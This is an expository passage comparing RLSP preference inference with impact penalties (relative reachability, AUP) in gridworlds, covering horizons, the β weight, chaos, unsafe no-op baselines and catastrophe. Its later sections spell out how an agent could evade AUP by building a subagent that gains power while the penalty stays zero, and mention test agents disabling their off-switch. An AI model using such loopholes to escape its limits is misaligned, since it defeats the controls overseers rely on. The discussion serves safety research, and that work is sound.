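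With the same uncertainty about the start, they also varied the horizon $T$ that RLSP assumes. If $T$ is too short, RLSP can infer little, because one or two actions could serve many different goals. If $T$ is too long, RLSP still learns what not to break but is worse at learning tasks. For example, someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted apples much. In the battery world, a horizon of 100 steps implies that Alice waited until step 98 to put the battery in, and hardly any reward would explain that. At worst, performance fell to about what the specified reward achieves alone.

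Shah argues in his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, that the state of the world is particularly well suited to showing which things should stay as they are. The test results fit this argument, since what RLSP learned about breakages held up better under a long horizon than what it learned about tasks. However, its advantage over relative reachability came from the tasks.

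### A second run of the same worlds

In their 2021 paper, Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP in the same five worlds. They gave it the original hand-written features because self-supervised learning cannot identify a particular square as a door. Deep RLSP behaved the same way as RLSP in all five. This check is useful but not independent, because three of the four authors had also worked on the 2019 paper. The 2021 experiments included no impact penalties, so the comparison with relative reachability still relies on the original experiment.

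They did add a much simpler method, which doesn't simulate the past. It scales the features of $s_0$ to a standard length and uses them directly as reward weights, on the assumption that whatever is present is good. It failed to protect the vase because the relevant feature counts broken vases, and that count was zero, so the weight was zero too. Lindner and colleagues expect that it would have worked if the feature had counted unbroken vases. In the battery world, the method rewarded the robot for saving the remaining battery. It did fairly well with the apples, but it also rewarded the robot for staying where it started, so the robot avoided the farthest tree.

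The Deep RLSP paper judges the far-away vase by a different standard. It says an algorithm should learn nothing significant there, because an intact vase that Alice never came near is weak evidence, and Deep RLSP met that standard. The standard is reasonable for an inference method, but the robot still breaks the vase. Deep RLSP also had no information about where Alice started, so not knowing the start isn't always enough to save the vase.

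Lindner and colleagues write that there is no clear way to set the balance between the specified and inferred rewards, which depends on the scales of the two rewards. They started with no weight on the inferred reward and raised it until the robot's behaviour changed. This worked because they had deliberately chosen specified rewards that lead to bad behaviour, so they knew a change was needed.

### What the design of the test decided

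Shah and colleagues designed the worlds to show the properties of RLSP, and RLSP had information that relative reachability did not use. Its features included every quantity in the true reward: broken vases, broken trains, apples in the basket and whether the train is running. In the main comparison, it also had Alice's starting point.

The researchers tuned the trade-off weight for every method, so the failures are more informative than the successes, as in the Box experiment. The penalties' results in the easy battery world show how much this tuning matters, since with a larger β both agents would have left the battery alone.

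Relative reachability has other baselines and a discounted form, and Shah and colleagues tested only one combination, but the choice of penalty matters less than one might expect. In the apple world the specified reward is zero, so the robot gains nothing by incurring a penalty. Any penalty that is zero when the robot does nothing will therefore lead it to do nothing, or at least nothing that carries a penalty.

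Shah and colleagues did not run AUP, so what follows is inferred from Turner and colleagues' formula and is not an experimental result. AUP never penalises the no-op, so with a specified reward of zero, the apple robot gets exactly 0 for doing nothing and can never get more. Picking an apple would change the value of almost any set of random auxiliary rewards, so an AUP robot would leave the apples on the trees at any positive β. Making "apples in the basket" an auxiliary reward wouldn't help, because AUP penalises changes in the robot's ability to earn that reward and never gives the robot the reward itself.

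In the hard battery world, delivering the battery earns nothing under the specified reward and changes what the robot can do later. AUP would therefore probably send the robot to the door and let the train stop. The stopped train would add no penalty, since it would also have stopped if the robot had done nothing.

In the easy version, AUP's result depends on β. Suppose each step with a running train earns 1, so the battery is worth up to 10. At the default β of 0.67, the changes in auxiliary value while AUP delivers the battery would have to add up to about 15 times the scale to outweigh that reward. This seems unlikely, so AUP would probably deliver the battery, and its results for apples and batteries would then match those of relative reachability.

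### Why RLSP did not face the penalty papers' worlds

As in the Sushi world, no human has acted in the penalty papers' other worlds before the agent arrives, so RLSP would leave the robot with only the specified reward.

In Turner and colleagues' five test worlds, the agent with no penalty pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a pacing human and disabled its off-switch. It passed only the other two tests, one with a vase on a belt and one with a pallet. RLSP would presumably do the same.

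An experimenter could invent a history for these worlds in which Alice, for instance, walks around the crate for 20 steps without wedging it in the corner. RLSP might then learn to keep the crate out of the corner, but the result would depend heavily on the invented history. If Alice had instead spent those steps on the far side of the room, RLSP would have little evidence of her preferences about the crate, as with the far-away vase.

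## When each approach blocks changes people want

In the hard battery world, both impact penalties kept the robot from delivering a battery that Alice wanted delivered, because the specified reward gave no reward for delivering it. The omelette example in the first section better shows how a penalty can allow a wanted change, because the specified reward does reward the omelette.

### Eggs, a vase and the choice of β

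Suppose that breaking the eggs and breaking the vase each produce a deviation of 0.5, and that the agent pays the penalty once for each. The specified reward is 1 for the omelette, while the shortcut through the vase saves time worth 0.05. The agent makes the omelette if

$$1 - 0.5\beta > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \beta < 2$$

and spares the vase if

$$0.05 - 0.5\beta < 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \beta > 0.1.$$

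Any β between 0.1 and 2 does both, which is what Krakovna and colleagues wanted from their two examples.

The range is wide because the omelette earns 20 times as much as the shortcut for the same deviation. In general, β has to be higher than the reward the damage earns per unit of deviation and lower than the reward the wanted change earns per unit. Small changes to the example can narrow or eliminate the range.

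| Version of the example | β must be above | β must be below |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.1 | 2 |
| Three eggs, with a total deviation of 0.875 under relative reachability | 0.1 | 1.14 |
| An urgent errand, where the shortcut is worth 1.2 | 2.4 | 2 (no β works) |
| The designer forgot to reward the omelette | 0.1 | 0 (no β works) |

In the last row, as in the apple and battery worlds, any positive β blocks a change that people would welcome but that the designer did not think to reward. The penalty weight can separate good changes from bad ones only where the designer has already rewarded the good ones.

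Timing also matters because, with an initial-state or inaction baseline, the penalty for the broken eggs recurs at every later step. If it applies 20 times before the episode ends, the total is $10\beta$ without discounting, so β must be below 0.1 for the omelette to be worth making. If the agent reaches the vase only on the last step, the penalty for breaking it applies once, and β must be above 0.1 to protect it, so no β satisfies both conditions.

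### Doing the job with the least measured impact

A penalty can also change how the agent completes a task. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that a robot asked for coffee might buy some, because making it would affect the water and the coffee maker. Suppose making coffee has a deviation 0.2 higher than buying it, and the trip to the café takes time worth 0.02. The robot then goes to the café at any β above 0.1, which includes every β that worked for the omelette. But buying coffee also spends Alice's money and uses the café's coffee, and a deviation measure that counted those might favour making it.

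In an example from Lindner and colleagues, no value of β makes an AI system prefer the reaction people want. The system runs a chemical plant and receives a reward proportional to the production rate, with a penalty of β times the mass of waste. Suppose one reaction yields 10 units of product and 2 kg of toxic waste, while another yields 10 units of product and 5 kg of harmless oxygen. People want the second reaction, but because the penalty depends only on mass, the system prefers the first at every positive β. Once β exceeds 5, it shuts the plant down.

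AUP has a limit of its own. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal usually pays 1 and ends the episode. After that, the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward, so the value of every auxiliary reward drops to 0 when it steps onto the goal:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| 0 - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right| = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) = \text{Scale}(s)$$

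The penalty divided by the scale is exactly 1, so the reward for reaching the goal is $1 - \beta$. For the robot with auxiliary values of 10, 8 and 6, both the penalty and the scale would be 24. Once $\beta$ exceeds 1, the reward for finishing the task is negative, while the reward for the no-op is still 0, so the agent avoids the goal until time runs out. This happens whatever auxiliary rewards the experimenters draw. If the goal were worth 5, the limit on $\beta$ would rise to 5.

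The limit comes from how the episode ends and has little to do with harm. AUP treats finishing the task like being switched off. This also helps explain why, in an earlier result, an AUP agent with the initial-state baseline left its off-switch alone only when β was above 1. With β that high, the agent had nothing to gain from reaching the goal, so it had no use for the extra time that disabling the switch would have given it.

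Even walking can count as a large change under AUP. Turner and colleagues found that with a low discount factor $\gamma$, the agent received a substantial penalty for moving, because the auxiliary values then depended heavily on its immediate surroundings. If the agent can earn an auxiliary reward only at one distant spot, a step away from that spot lowers the auxiliary value by a fraction $1-\gamma$ compared with the no-op, which is 0.4% at their default $\gamma$ of 0.996 but 30% if $\gamma$ is 0.7.

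### When every action counts as large

If the deviation measure compares states of the world in full detail, almost any action leads to a state far from the baseline, because small differences grow in a chaotic world. Daniel Filan gives an example in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* (2019), an online discussion that Turner started. A computer that does anything important gives off heat, which moves air molecules and changes later weather. People then do things at different times, meet different people and have different children.

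Lindner and colleagues argue that in chaotic environments, impact penalties give an agent an incentive to do nothing. For most values of β, the weight on the penalty, the agent doesn't act. If the designer lowers β until it does, the penalty may no longer prevent damage, because it doesn't distinguish damage from the ordinary effects of chaos.

The effect on the vase can be even worse. Suppose every step the robot takes already has a deviation of 0.9, and breaking the vase raises the deviation to 0.95 for one step. The short route takes 10 steps and the long route takes 12.

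| | Short route, breaking the vase | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Specified reward | 1 | 0.95 |
| Total deviation | 9.05 | 10.8 |

The short route is better than the long route at every β, and its advantage grows as β rises because two extra steps add more deviation than a broken vase. Above a β of about 0.11, the robot does not go to the door.

How much an impact penalty restricts an agent depends on which actions have chaotic effects. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, which an agent needs for many different tasks, from atypical ones. The penalty makes the agent useless if moving around has a large measured impact, but restricts it much less if only firing an onboard weapon does.

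The problem also gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting. A robot with a crude model of the world doesn't foresee that walking across the room will change next month's weather, so it receives no penalty for that change. Limiting the robot's predictions would be a poor remedy, because it needs good predictions to avoid breaking things.

A coarser description of the world helps to some extent. An agent that forecasts demand for an online shop can work with totals instead of modelling each customer. But coarse features can be chaotic too, such as whether it rains on a particular day. An advanced agent might also change its own features to predict better, and the designer would then lose control over how coarse they are.

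In her answer in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna is more worried about irrelevant detail than about chaos. Most random auxiliary rewards over full physical states would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Krakovna expects chaos would cause little trouble if the designer could find a set of rewards about things that matter. Breaking a vase makes it harder to earn a reward for having vases around, even if every action also changes the future in other ways.

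Turner disputes that random rewards have this problem in the version of AUP he proposed for the real world. That version defines rewards over what the agent observes, such as the number of blue pixels in its camera image. If someone paints part of a wall yellow, the agent can still look elsewhere, so its ability to earn such a reward hardly changes. Relative reachability could count the same paint as a large change, because every state with the old wall might be out of reach. Turner's argument deals with air molecules that the camera can't detect, but it doesn't show that a robot's ordinary actions would always have a small penalty. The effect of the discount factor on walking suggests that they might not.

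### Lowering β a little at a time

Outside an experiment, a designer has no hidden true reward to check β against. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the specified reward, because multiplying that reward by 10 also multiplies the right β by 10. Turner and colleagues suggest that β loosely reflects how wrong the designer thinks the specified reward might be.

They also propose starting with a high β, at which the agent does almost nothing, and lowering it until the agent does something useful. The designer therefore errs on the side of caution with each value tried. Turner describes the same procedure as gradually increasing how much impact the agent may have.

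Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that the range of useful values could be small and hard to find safely. Lindner and colleagues add that lowering β in fixed steps may skip it. In the omelette example, a designer who starts at 10 and subtracts 2.5 each time gets no omelette at 2.5 and a broken vase at 0. Halving β gives 1.25 after three tries, which works. Any divisor below 20 would succeed, since the top of the range is 20 times the bottom, but the designer doesn't know this ratio in advance. If the useful range were 0.1 to 0.15, halving could skip it by going from 0.16 to 0.08.

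Turner's answer is that the designer can work out a safe step size from a few rough estimates. A simplified version has three options and caps the specified reward at 1. The agent can do nothing, carry out a reasonable plan with a reward of 0.5 and a deviation of 1, or cause a catastrophe with a reward of 1 and a deviation of 10. The best option then depends on β:

| β | Best option for the agent |
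|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | do nothing |
| Between 0.056 and 0.5 | the reasonable plan |
| Below 0.056 | the catastrophe |

At the lower boundary, the catastrophe's extra reward of 0.5 equals the penalty on its extra deviation of 9. The values of β that produce the reasonable plan span a factor of 9, so a designer who halves β each time will try at least three of them before reaching values that produce the catastrophe. Without the cap this would fail, because a catastrophic plan's reward could be large enough to outweigh any penalty.

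The designer also needs a safe starting value for β. Turner suggests measuring the impact of something trivial, such as making one paperclip, and setting β so that the agent can have at most about that much impact.

This depends on the catastrophe having a much larger deviation than the reasonable plan. If the catastrophe's deviation were below 2 in this example, lowering β would make the catastrophe worthwhile before the reasonable plan. That could easily happen in a chaotic world, where most actions have about the same deviation. Turner accepts that any estimate of the ratio would be informal. He adds that each new β takes more training, so a developer under competitive pressure may be tempted to lower β too fast.

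### The messy room and the moving boxes

The reward RLSP infers also discourages change, because RLSP assumes that Alice was working towards the state in which the robot finds the room. Shah and Krasheninnikov note that if the room is a mess, the inferred reward won't favour cleaning it, even if the specified reward does.

Inferring preferences from the state of the world can protect a mess as strongly as it protects the vase. Suppose a book has been lying on the floor, and Alice had five chances to pick it up. If she were indifferent, she would have had a 50% chance of picking it up each time. The calculation used for the five crossings in the second section then gives odds of 29 to 1 that she wants the book left there rather than being indifferent to it.

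The calculation goes wrong because the model treats Alice's lapses as random and independent, so it can't represent someone who dislikes the mess but puts off tidying day after day. It also leaves out her effort. In Shah and colleagues' version, the reward depends only on the state, so the effort of picking up a book doesn't lower Alice's reward unless the designer includes a feature for it. With such a feature, the book would be weaker evidence, like the dust on the vase.

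By symmetry with the vase, the inferred weight for leaving the book would be about 1.2. If Alice asks the robot to tidy up and the specified reward for clearing the book is 1, the robot clears it only if λ is above 1.2. To protect the vase from a shortcut worth 0.05, λ must be below 24. Both figures assume that each weight counts once. As with β, the designer has to find a value within a range, but the robot's resistance to change now varies by feature. RLSP can favour a change if the room contains evidence that Alice worked for it, which is why its robot delivered the battery.

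Shah argues more generally that a robot can't do better than the people it learns from unless it has a good model of their mistakes. This is one of his reasons for not using the inferred reward as a robot's only goal.

His other example is a robot that arrives the day before Alice moves house. Her home is full of packed boxes, so the robot may infer that she likes living among them. This can happen because RLSP's model has a finite horizon. It ends Alice's plan when the robot arrives, so it assigns no value to anything she hopes to gain afterwards.

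Suppose Alice has packed ten boxes. An indifferent person who packs each box with probability 1/2 would pack all ten with probability 1/1,024. If Alice gains 4 units from each packed box, the probability is about 0.83, so the odds are about 850 to 1 that she likes boxes. In fact, she wants her belongings in the new home tomorrow, but the model assumes her plan ends when the robot arrives, so a person with that wish would pack no more often than an indifferent one. If the plan continued past the robot's arrival, the wish to move could explain the boxes equally well, and the robot would need other evidence to choose between the two explanations.

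Shah sees no good reason for the finite horizon. He and his colleagues inherited it from the method they adapted, which learns from demonstrations. It is much more reasonable there to assume that the plan ends with the recording. They noticed the mistake when the work was nearly done, and kept the assumption because it worked well enough in their gridworlds. A longer horizon would help with the boxes but not with the messy room, because Alice was not planning to leave a messy room behind.

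### Three demands on an impact measure

Shah wants an impact measure to prevent catastrophes, let the agent do what people want, and be neutral about values, so that nobody has to specify what people care about. He doubts that any measure can do all three. A measure that stops the agent from doing anything would be safe and neutral, so the difficulty is in also letting the agent do what people want.

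He illustrates the conflict with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. In a world where people valued human superiority at games highly enough, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A neutral measure would assign it the same impact in that world as in ours, so a penalty based on that measure would have to either allow the catastrophe in that world or block a harmless program in ours.

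Shah worries that no β will work for relative reachability or AUP. A low β would let catastrophes through, a high one would block useful work, and he expects values in between to do some of each. The omelette example shows that a good β can exist in a small case, but it covers only one wanted change and one unwanted one. In a larger world, a single β has to be low enough to allow every change people want and high enough to stop every catastrophe. Shah says he has not proved that this is impossible.

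Inferring preferences from the state of the world is not neutral about values, since it aims to learn what people value. This lets the agent make changes that people want. Shah hopes to use this method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), to prevent some bad outcomes, though not all, without asking more of the people who supervise the agent. He does not offer it as a replacement for impact measures.

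Turner thought these three demands were about right, but preferred to ask which designs stop an agent from either changing the world so that people can no longer get what they want or gaining so much power that they can no longer correct it. The AlphaGo argument has less force against this narrower idea of catastrophe, since a program that only plays Go does neither in most imaginable worlds. Turner also points out that an AUP agent has some guidance about what people want, because it still follows the specified reward and people can switch it off if they dislike what it starts to do. He expects such an agent to do useful work, though he concedes that nobody could simply ask it to solve all of humanity's problems.

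In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna suspects that no impact measure can be both useful and entirely neutral about human values, so she would drop neutrality as a requirement. She thinks a measure only has to be easier to design than a full account of those values. She counts the reward inferred by RLSP as an impact measure that plausibly meets this standard, since it needs no human input beyond the state of the world. A set of auxiliary rewards that covers a broad sample of what people care about might also meet it.

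Filan doubted that penalising impact would save much human input. He expected an impact measure to need a description of the world very close to the one people use when they judge what is valuable. Getting that description might take as much input as learning the values directly, and anyone who had the values would not need the penalty. He called this an impression rather than a belief. Krakovna thought the best way to find out was to try impact measures beyond gridworlds, for example on Atari games.

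## When each approach lets harm through

### The vase nobody had to avoid

The five crossings in the second section gave odds of 29 to 1 that Alice cares about the vase. In that example, the two routes were equally long.

Suppose instead that the vase stands on a detour that gives Alice 6 units less reward than the direct route. If she is indifferent to the vase, she takes the detour with probability $1/(1+e^6) \approx 0.0025$ at each crossing, and the vase survives all five crossings with probability 0.988. If breaking it would lower her reward by a further 4 units, the vase survives with probability above 0.999. Finding the vase intact therefore gives odds of only about 1.01 to 1 that she cares about it. She would have to cross the room nearly 1,400 times before an intact vase gave odds of 29 to 1 again.

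With the same prior as before (a standard deviation of 1), the inferred weight also shrinks, from about $-1.2$ to about $-0.012$. The robot gains 0.125 by trampling the vase, so the designer would have to set λ below about 0.1 to protect it, whereas any value below 9 was enough before. This is why RLSP's robot broke the far-away vase in one of the five test worlds.

This gap is a problem because people tend to keep fragile things where nobody will bump into them. If Alice carried an heirloom vase up to a high shelf, the effort she took is evidence that she values it, but the robot can use that evidence only if the horizon $T$ reaches back to that day. With a shorter horizon, the robot can't infer much from finding the vase intact, because nobody had a reason to climb up there whether or not Alice valued it.

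Oxygen is the extreme case. Nothing Alice does can change the amount in the air, so the odds do not change. Shah and colleagues expect this to matter little for household robots but think it may become important for more capable systems.

Shah has also warned that RLSP might infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the air. Suppose Alice lit a gas heater on five nights, and the list of features includes carbon dioxide but not warmth. The same calculation as for the five crossings gives odds of 29 to 1 that she likes carbon dioxide.

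### When the horizon is wrong

When Shah and colleagues varied the horizon $T$, they left Alice's starting point uncertain, because with a known start and a wrong $T$, RLSP often detects that the start is inconsistent with the robot's initial state. In a real robot, detecting this would at least be a useful warning.

A simplified calculation shows why too long a horizon spoiled the tasks RLSP learned but not the prohibitions. Suppose Alice always finds it as easy to break the vase as to spare it, and as easy to pick an apple as to leave it. The robot sees an intact vase and two apples in the basket.

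| Chances the robot assumes Alice had | Odds that she cares about the vase | Value of an apple to her that best fits two picked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | none (two apples need two chances) |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 29 to 1 | −0.4 |
| 20 | over 700,000 to 1 | −2.2 |

If the robot overestimates how many chances Alice had to act, it counts extra occasions on which she could have broken the vase and didn't, which only makes it surer of its correct belief that the vase should not be broken. But it also counts extra occasions on which she could have picked an apple and didn't, so it ends up believing that she dislikes apples. The overestimate also strengthens mistaken prohibitions, such as the one against moving the book that Alice never got round to picking up.

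Underestimating the horizon lets harm through. Shah and colleagues conclude that RLSP does not hurt even with a wrong horizon, since at worst the robot does about as well as with the specified reward alone. But that reward leads the robot to break the vase. They also suspect that a wrong horizon could do more harm in the real world than in their gridworlds. People make long plans with many stages, and a robot that considers only the last stage might infer a bad reward instead of a weak one. They did not know whether this would be a problem in practice.

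### Missing features, wrong dynamics and other people

RLSP can't protect the floor if the designer left scratches off the list of features. Relative reachability needs no such list, so a scratch that the robot can't repair adds to the penalty as long as the state description records scratches. If the description leaves them out, neither approach protects the floor.

A robot that infers preferences from the state of the world can get them backwards if its model of how the world changes is wrong. For example, a robot that doesn't know dust settles by itself would conclude that Alice wanted it on her vase. If putting the dust there took 2 units of effort, the probability that she would have done it is 0.12 if she were indifferent to dust and 0.88 if she gained 4 units from it. The robot would therefore put the odds that she likes dust at about 7 to 1, whereas with a correct model they would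 be about 1.1 to 1. A dusty vase does little harm, but mould also appears by itself, and a robot that made the same mistake about mould would have a reason to leave it growing.

RLSP also assumes that only one person has acted in the environment, which can be false. Suppose Alice shares the room with Ben, who has broken three of her four vases. If the robot attributes everything to a single person who had one chance to break each vase, the odds are about 11,000 to 1 against that person minding a breakage by 4 units. The robot then has no reason to spare the last vase, which Alice may value more than she ever valued the other three. Recent changes in preferences cause a similar problem, because the state of the room may not reflect them yet. For example, if a baby began to crawl yesterday, the floor is still arranged for adults.

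### When doing nothing is dangerous

The problems so far arise because RLSP depends on what people did. An impact penalty instead treats whatever would happen if the agent did nothing as safe.

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it.

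Counting all change instead of only losses makes this worse. Suppose the agent's auxiliary values add up to 24 while the car is on the road and the cup is full, 22 if the coffee has spilled, and 2 after the crash that happens if the agent does nothing. A penalty on losses alone is zero whether or not the agent spills the coffee. A penalty on all change is 22 for careful driving and 20 for driving with spilled coffee, so spilling is penalised slightly less. AUP then divides these penalties by the value after the no-op, which is 2, giving 11 and 10. At the default β of 0.67, even careful driving would have a penalty of about 7, while doing nothing has a penalty of zero. Unless the specified reward for driving is very large, the agent does best by letting the car crash.

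Lindner and colleagues consider the stepwise baseline particularly risky here, because it compares each action with what would happen if the driver let go of the wheel at that step. An inaction baseline avoids this if the car starts out parked, but not if the agent takes over from a human at speed. Krakovna and colleagues suggest replacing the no-op with something like "follow the road", though they find it hard to define such a default without referring to the task. An expert could write a safe default policy by hand, but Lindner and colleagues point out that this takes time and isn't always possible. They think impact penalties can't be used for tasks that need continuous control until this problem is solved.

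RLSP doesn't have this difficulty. If Alice has been careful with her coffee, the weight it infers on spilled coffee applies whatever would have happened to the car.

### The bucket by the pool

Some changes matter a great deal to people but barely affect an agent's options. In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket at the edge holds water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The robot's fastest route is to run through the pool and kick the bucket in.

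Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people care about. If they just want a bucketful of water, the robot can dip the bucket back in. If they had balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring it would take a lot of difficult work. If the water came from the last bath of somebody's late husband, nobody can restore it.

An impact penalty with no information about human preferences is the same in all three cases. Suppose kicking the bucket saves time worth 0.05 and has a deviation of 0.01. The robot then kicks the bucket if β is below 5 and goes around it if β is above 5, however much anyone values the water. Armstrong rejects always going around, because almost every action causes irreversible harm according to some possible set of values, and a robot that avoided all such actions could not act.

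Replying to Armstrong's post, Turner wrote that AUP was never meant to work out which changes people object to. He expected an AUP agent to walk around the bucket, since kicking it would disturb most auxiliary rewards, and thought the important thing was that the agent doesn't take power away from people. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, proposed judging the water by its later effects. If the wrong salts would make a nuclear reactor explode, an agent could predict that large change without knowing anybody's values. This works for the industrial water but not for the husband's bath, which has no physical consequences to predict.

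Krakovna agreed that a measure without any information about preferences can't distinguish the cases. She would lower β when the task is urgent, such as when there is a fire on the far side of the pool, and give more weight to states or auxiliary rewards that people value. Those weights could come from the state of the world instead of human instruction. Armstrong accepted this. He thinks low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can still agree about what counts as a small change.

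RLSP would protect the bathwater only if the widow had gone out of her way to keep it and the features distinguished it from other water. As with the far-away vase, a bucket in a corner that nobody uses would still be there whether or not she cared about it, so RLSP could not infer that she wants it kept.

Excluding the chaotic effects discussed in the previous section from the penalty leaves a similar gap. A designer might do this so that the agent can move at all, but Krakovna pointed out in her AXRP interview that the agent could then use those effects on purpose. In her example, an agent gives Charlie apricots for breakfast instead of the biscuits he wants, because it has worked out that this will change how he votes. Under Hobson's rule, an agent would be excused for weather it can't foresee, but not for twitching its elbow after calculating that this would cause a hurricane. Krakovna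 thought it might help to train agents to act in ways people can understand, but she knew of no good definition of which effects to exclude.

### The last vase in a wrecked room

Relative reachability protects less and less as damage mounts, because each breakage adds half as much to the penalty as the one before.

The task can incur most of the possible penalty, which leaves little to deter further harm. An agent that breaks three eggs for an omelette can still reach one eighth of the states. If it then burns down the kitchen, the deviation rises by at most 0.125. With β at 1 and each change counted once, the agent would burn down the kitchen to save time worth 0.13. AUP is less prone to this problem because it divides each change by what the agent could still earn. Losing half of the remaining value gives a ratio of 0.5, however much the agent has already lost.

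RLSP may not help in a wrecked room either. If its model includes the earthquake that broke the other vases, they are no evidence that Alice doesn't care about vases. If the model omits the earthquake, the robot will infer, as it did with Ben, that people here don't mind breaking things.

### An agent that builds a helper

AUP limits the agent's own ability to earn other rewards. Armstrong objects that the agent could build a second agent, or subagent, and let that one become powerful.

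His clearest example is in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. A robot is rewarded for pressing a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Teleporters line the corridor, and if the robot steps on one, it can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that the robot can't reach without teleporting. Moving closer to a teleporter makes this reward easier to earn, which adds to the penalty. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. With a high β, it zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest one, so the penalty works as intended.

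Now suppose the robot can build a subagent from parts lying nearby.

1. While building, it stays two moves from a teleporter. Its fastest way to earn the auxiliary reward is still to walk there itself, so the measured value doesn't change and there is no penalty.
2. Once the subagent is running, the robot takes no-ops for ever. Under the stepwise baseline, the no-op never has a penalty.
3. The subagent steps on a teleporter, jumps to the blue button and earns the specified reward.

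Switching on the subagent could change what the robot can do. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) explains how to avoid this. The robot programs the subagent so that, if the robot ever pursues the auxiliary reward, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to keep the measured value constant. Once it is clear that the robot is not pursuing that reward, the subagent can do anything.

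The inaction baseline is harder to evade. In a second example, the robot starts eight moves from the red button and gets a penalty for coming any closer. The short way to the blue button passes the red one and takes 9 turns, while the long way takes 28. A subagent can take the short way without adding to the penalty, since the robot itself stays eight moves away. Building a subagent therefore saves time if it takes fewer than 19 turns. However, the robot must not be able to give the subagent orders, because the option of ordering it onto the red button would raise the robot's measured ability. The subagent also has to stay off the red button, since the robot could otherwise earn the auxiliary reward just by waiting. Under these conditions, AUP limits only what the robot and subagent actually do, although it was supposed to limit what the robot could do.

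Armstrong's more general argument doesn't depend on a subagent. AUP calculates an agent's power from the actions it could take in the future, so the agent can lower its measured power by restricting those actions. For example, a robot that disabled its own ability to turn could walk straight past the red button.

The penalty could include the subagent's abilities, but the designer would then have to define a subagent. Armstrong asks how a robot programmed to go past the red button differs from a boulder that rolls past it. Counting the abilities of everything in the environment would include people's abilities too, which might give the agent a reason to keep people from becoming more capable.

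Penalties on losses are harder to evade with a subagent under the inaction baseline. If there is only one set of legs and the robot gives it to the subagent, the robot can no longer reach the red button and is penalised. Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine AUP much more than relative reachability, which aims to keep the agent able to reach many states rather than limit its power. But with a stepwise baseline, relative reachability has the same loophole once the subagent exists, because the no-op still has no penalty.

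### Replies to the subagent objection

In a comment on the *Appendix*, Turner called this the main remaining challenge in impact measurement. He thought the problem came from a design choice rather than the difficulty of specifying human values, and that it should be possible to define an agent's power in a way that closes the loophole.

Turner later proposed using the specified reward as the auxiliary reward and penalising only increases in the agent's ability to earn it. An agent seeks power to earn more of its own reward, so it would be hard to gain useful power without increasing that ability. Armstrong found a way around this too, in which the robot programs the subagent to hold the robot back for one turn if the robot finishes building on time, but not if it finishes a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then have the same value, so the penalty is zero throughout.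 Turner largely accepted the point but expected a further design change to deal with it. His proposal also no longer protects the vase, since breaking it doesn't make the robot better at reaching doors.

It is less clear how easily an agent could do this outside a constructed example. Armstrong admits that the subagent has to satisfy many conditions at once, especially when there are many auxiliary rewards. He answers that an intelligent agent has many more actions to choose from than a robot in a gridworld, and that the subagent only has to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. This suggests that the objection matters least for a household robot and most for the very capable agents that impact penalties were first meant to restrain.

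*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate objectives: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off-switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. Large gaps between their weights put them in strict order of priority. The low-impact objective extends AUP. Nayebi proves that the agent remains corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it or switch it off. The guarantee also covers agents that create other agents, and it allows for some error in what the agent has learned. This addresses Armstrong's worry about power without relying on the impact penalty alone.

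### What each side claims about catastrophe

Shah doesn't claim that RLSP would prevent a catastrophe. When a reader asked which part of an AI using RLSP would do that, he said it depended more on the rest of the system. His tentative answer was that RLSP could form part of an AI that follows human norms and so does nothing too extreme, but he added that RLSP solves none of the theoretical problems with building such an AI.

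Krakovna is more hopeful about impact penalties. In the AXRP interview, she argued that many catastrophes are side effects, such as an AI turning the earth into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible. Human values are complicated, and it may be easier to describe a few things people don't want. She called this "minimalistic value alignment", in which the agent might not do what people want but would at least avoid disaster.

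She also warned that developers might trust a penalty that worked in tests and leave out other safeguards, and that the agent might then find a way to game it. Building a subagent may be one such way, because a penalty could pass every test on agents that are unable to build one.

The table compares the two approaches on the kinds of harm discussed so far, assuming the designer has chosen suitable values of λ and β.

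| Harm | Reward inferred by RLSP | Impact penalty | Caught by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a vase that Alice has often walked around | catches it | catches it | both |
| Breaking a vase that was never in anyone's way | misses it | catches it | penalty |
| Using up something people need but never affected, such as oxygen | misses it | catches it if the loss is hard to reverse | penalty |
| Disabling the off-switch | misses it unless people's past behaviour shows that they value the switch | catches it if all change counts and the agent looks far enough ahead | penalty |
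| Letting a train stop that Alice has kept running | catches it | misses it | RLSP |
| Spilling coffee in a car that would crash if the agent did nothing | catches it if Alice has been careful with coffee | misses it | RLSP |
| Tipping out a keepsake that looks like ordinary water and that nobody has had to protect | misses it | misses it, if β allows tipping out ordinary water | **neither** |
| Breaking the last vase where people seem to have broken the rest | misses it | nearly misses it under relative reachability | **neither** |
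| Damaging something that the description of the world leaves out | misses it | misses it | **neither** |
| Causing damage that the agent's model doesn't predict | misses it | misses it | **neither** |
| Gaining power through a subagent | misses it | misses it with a stepwise baseline, and often under AUP with an inaction baseline | **neither** |

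## Replacing the perfect world model: larger environments and language-model agents

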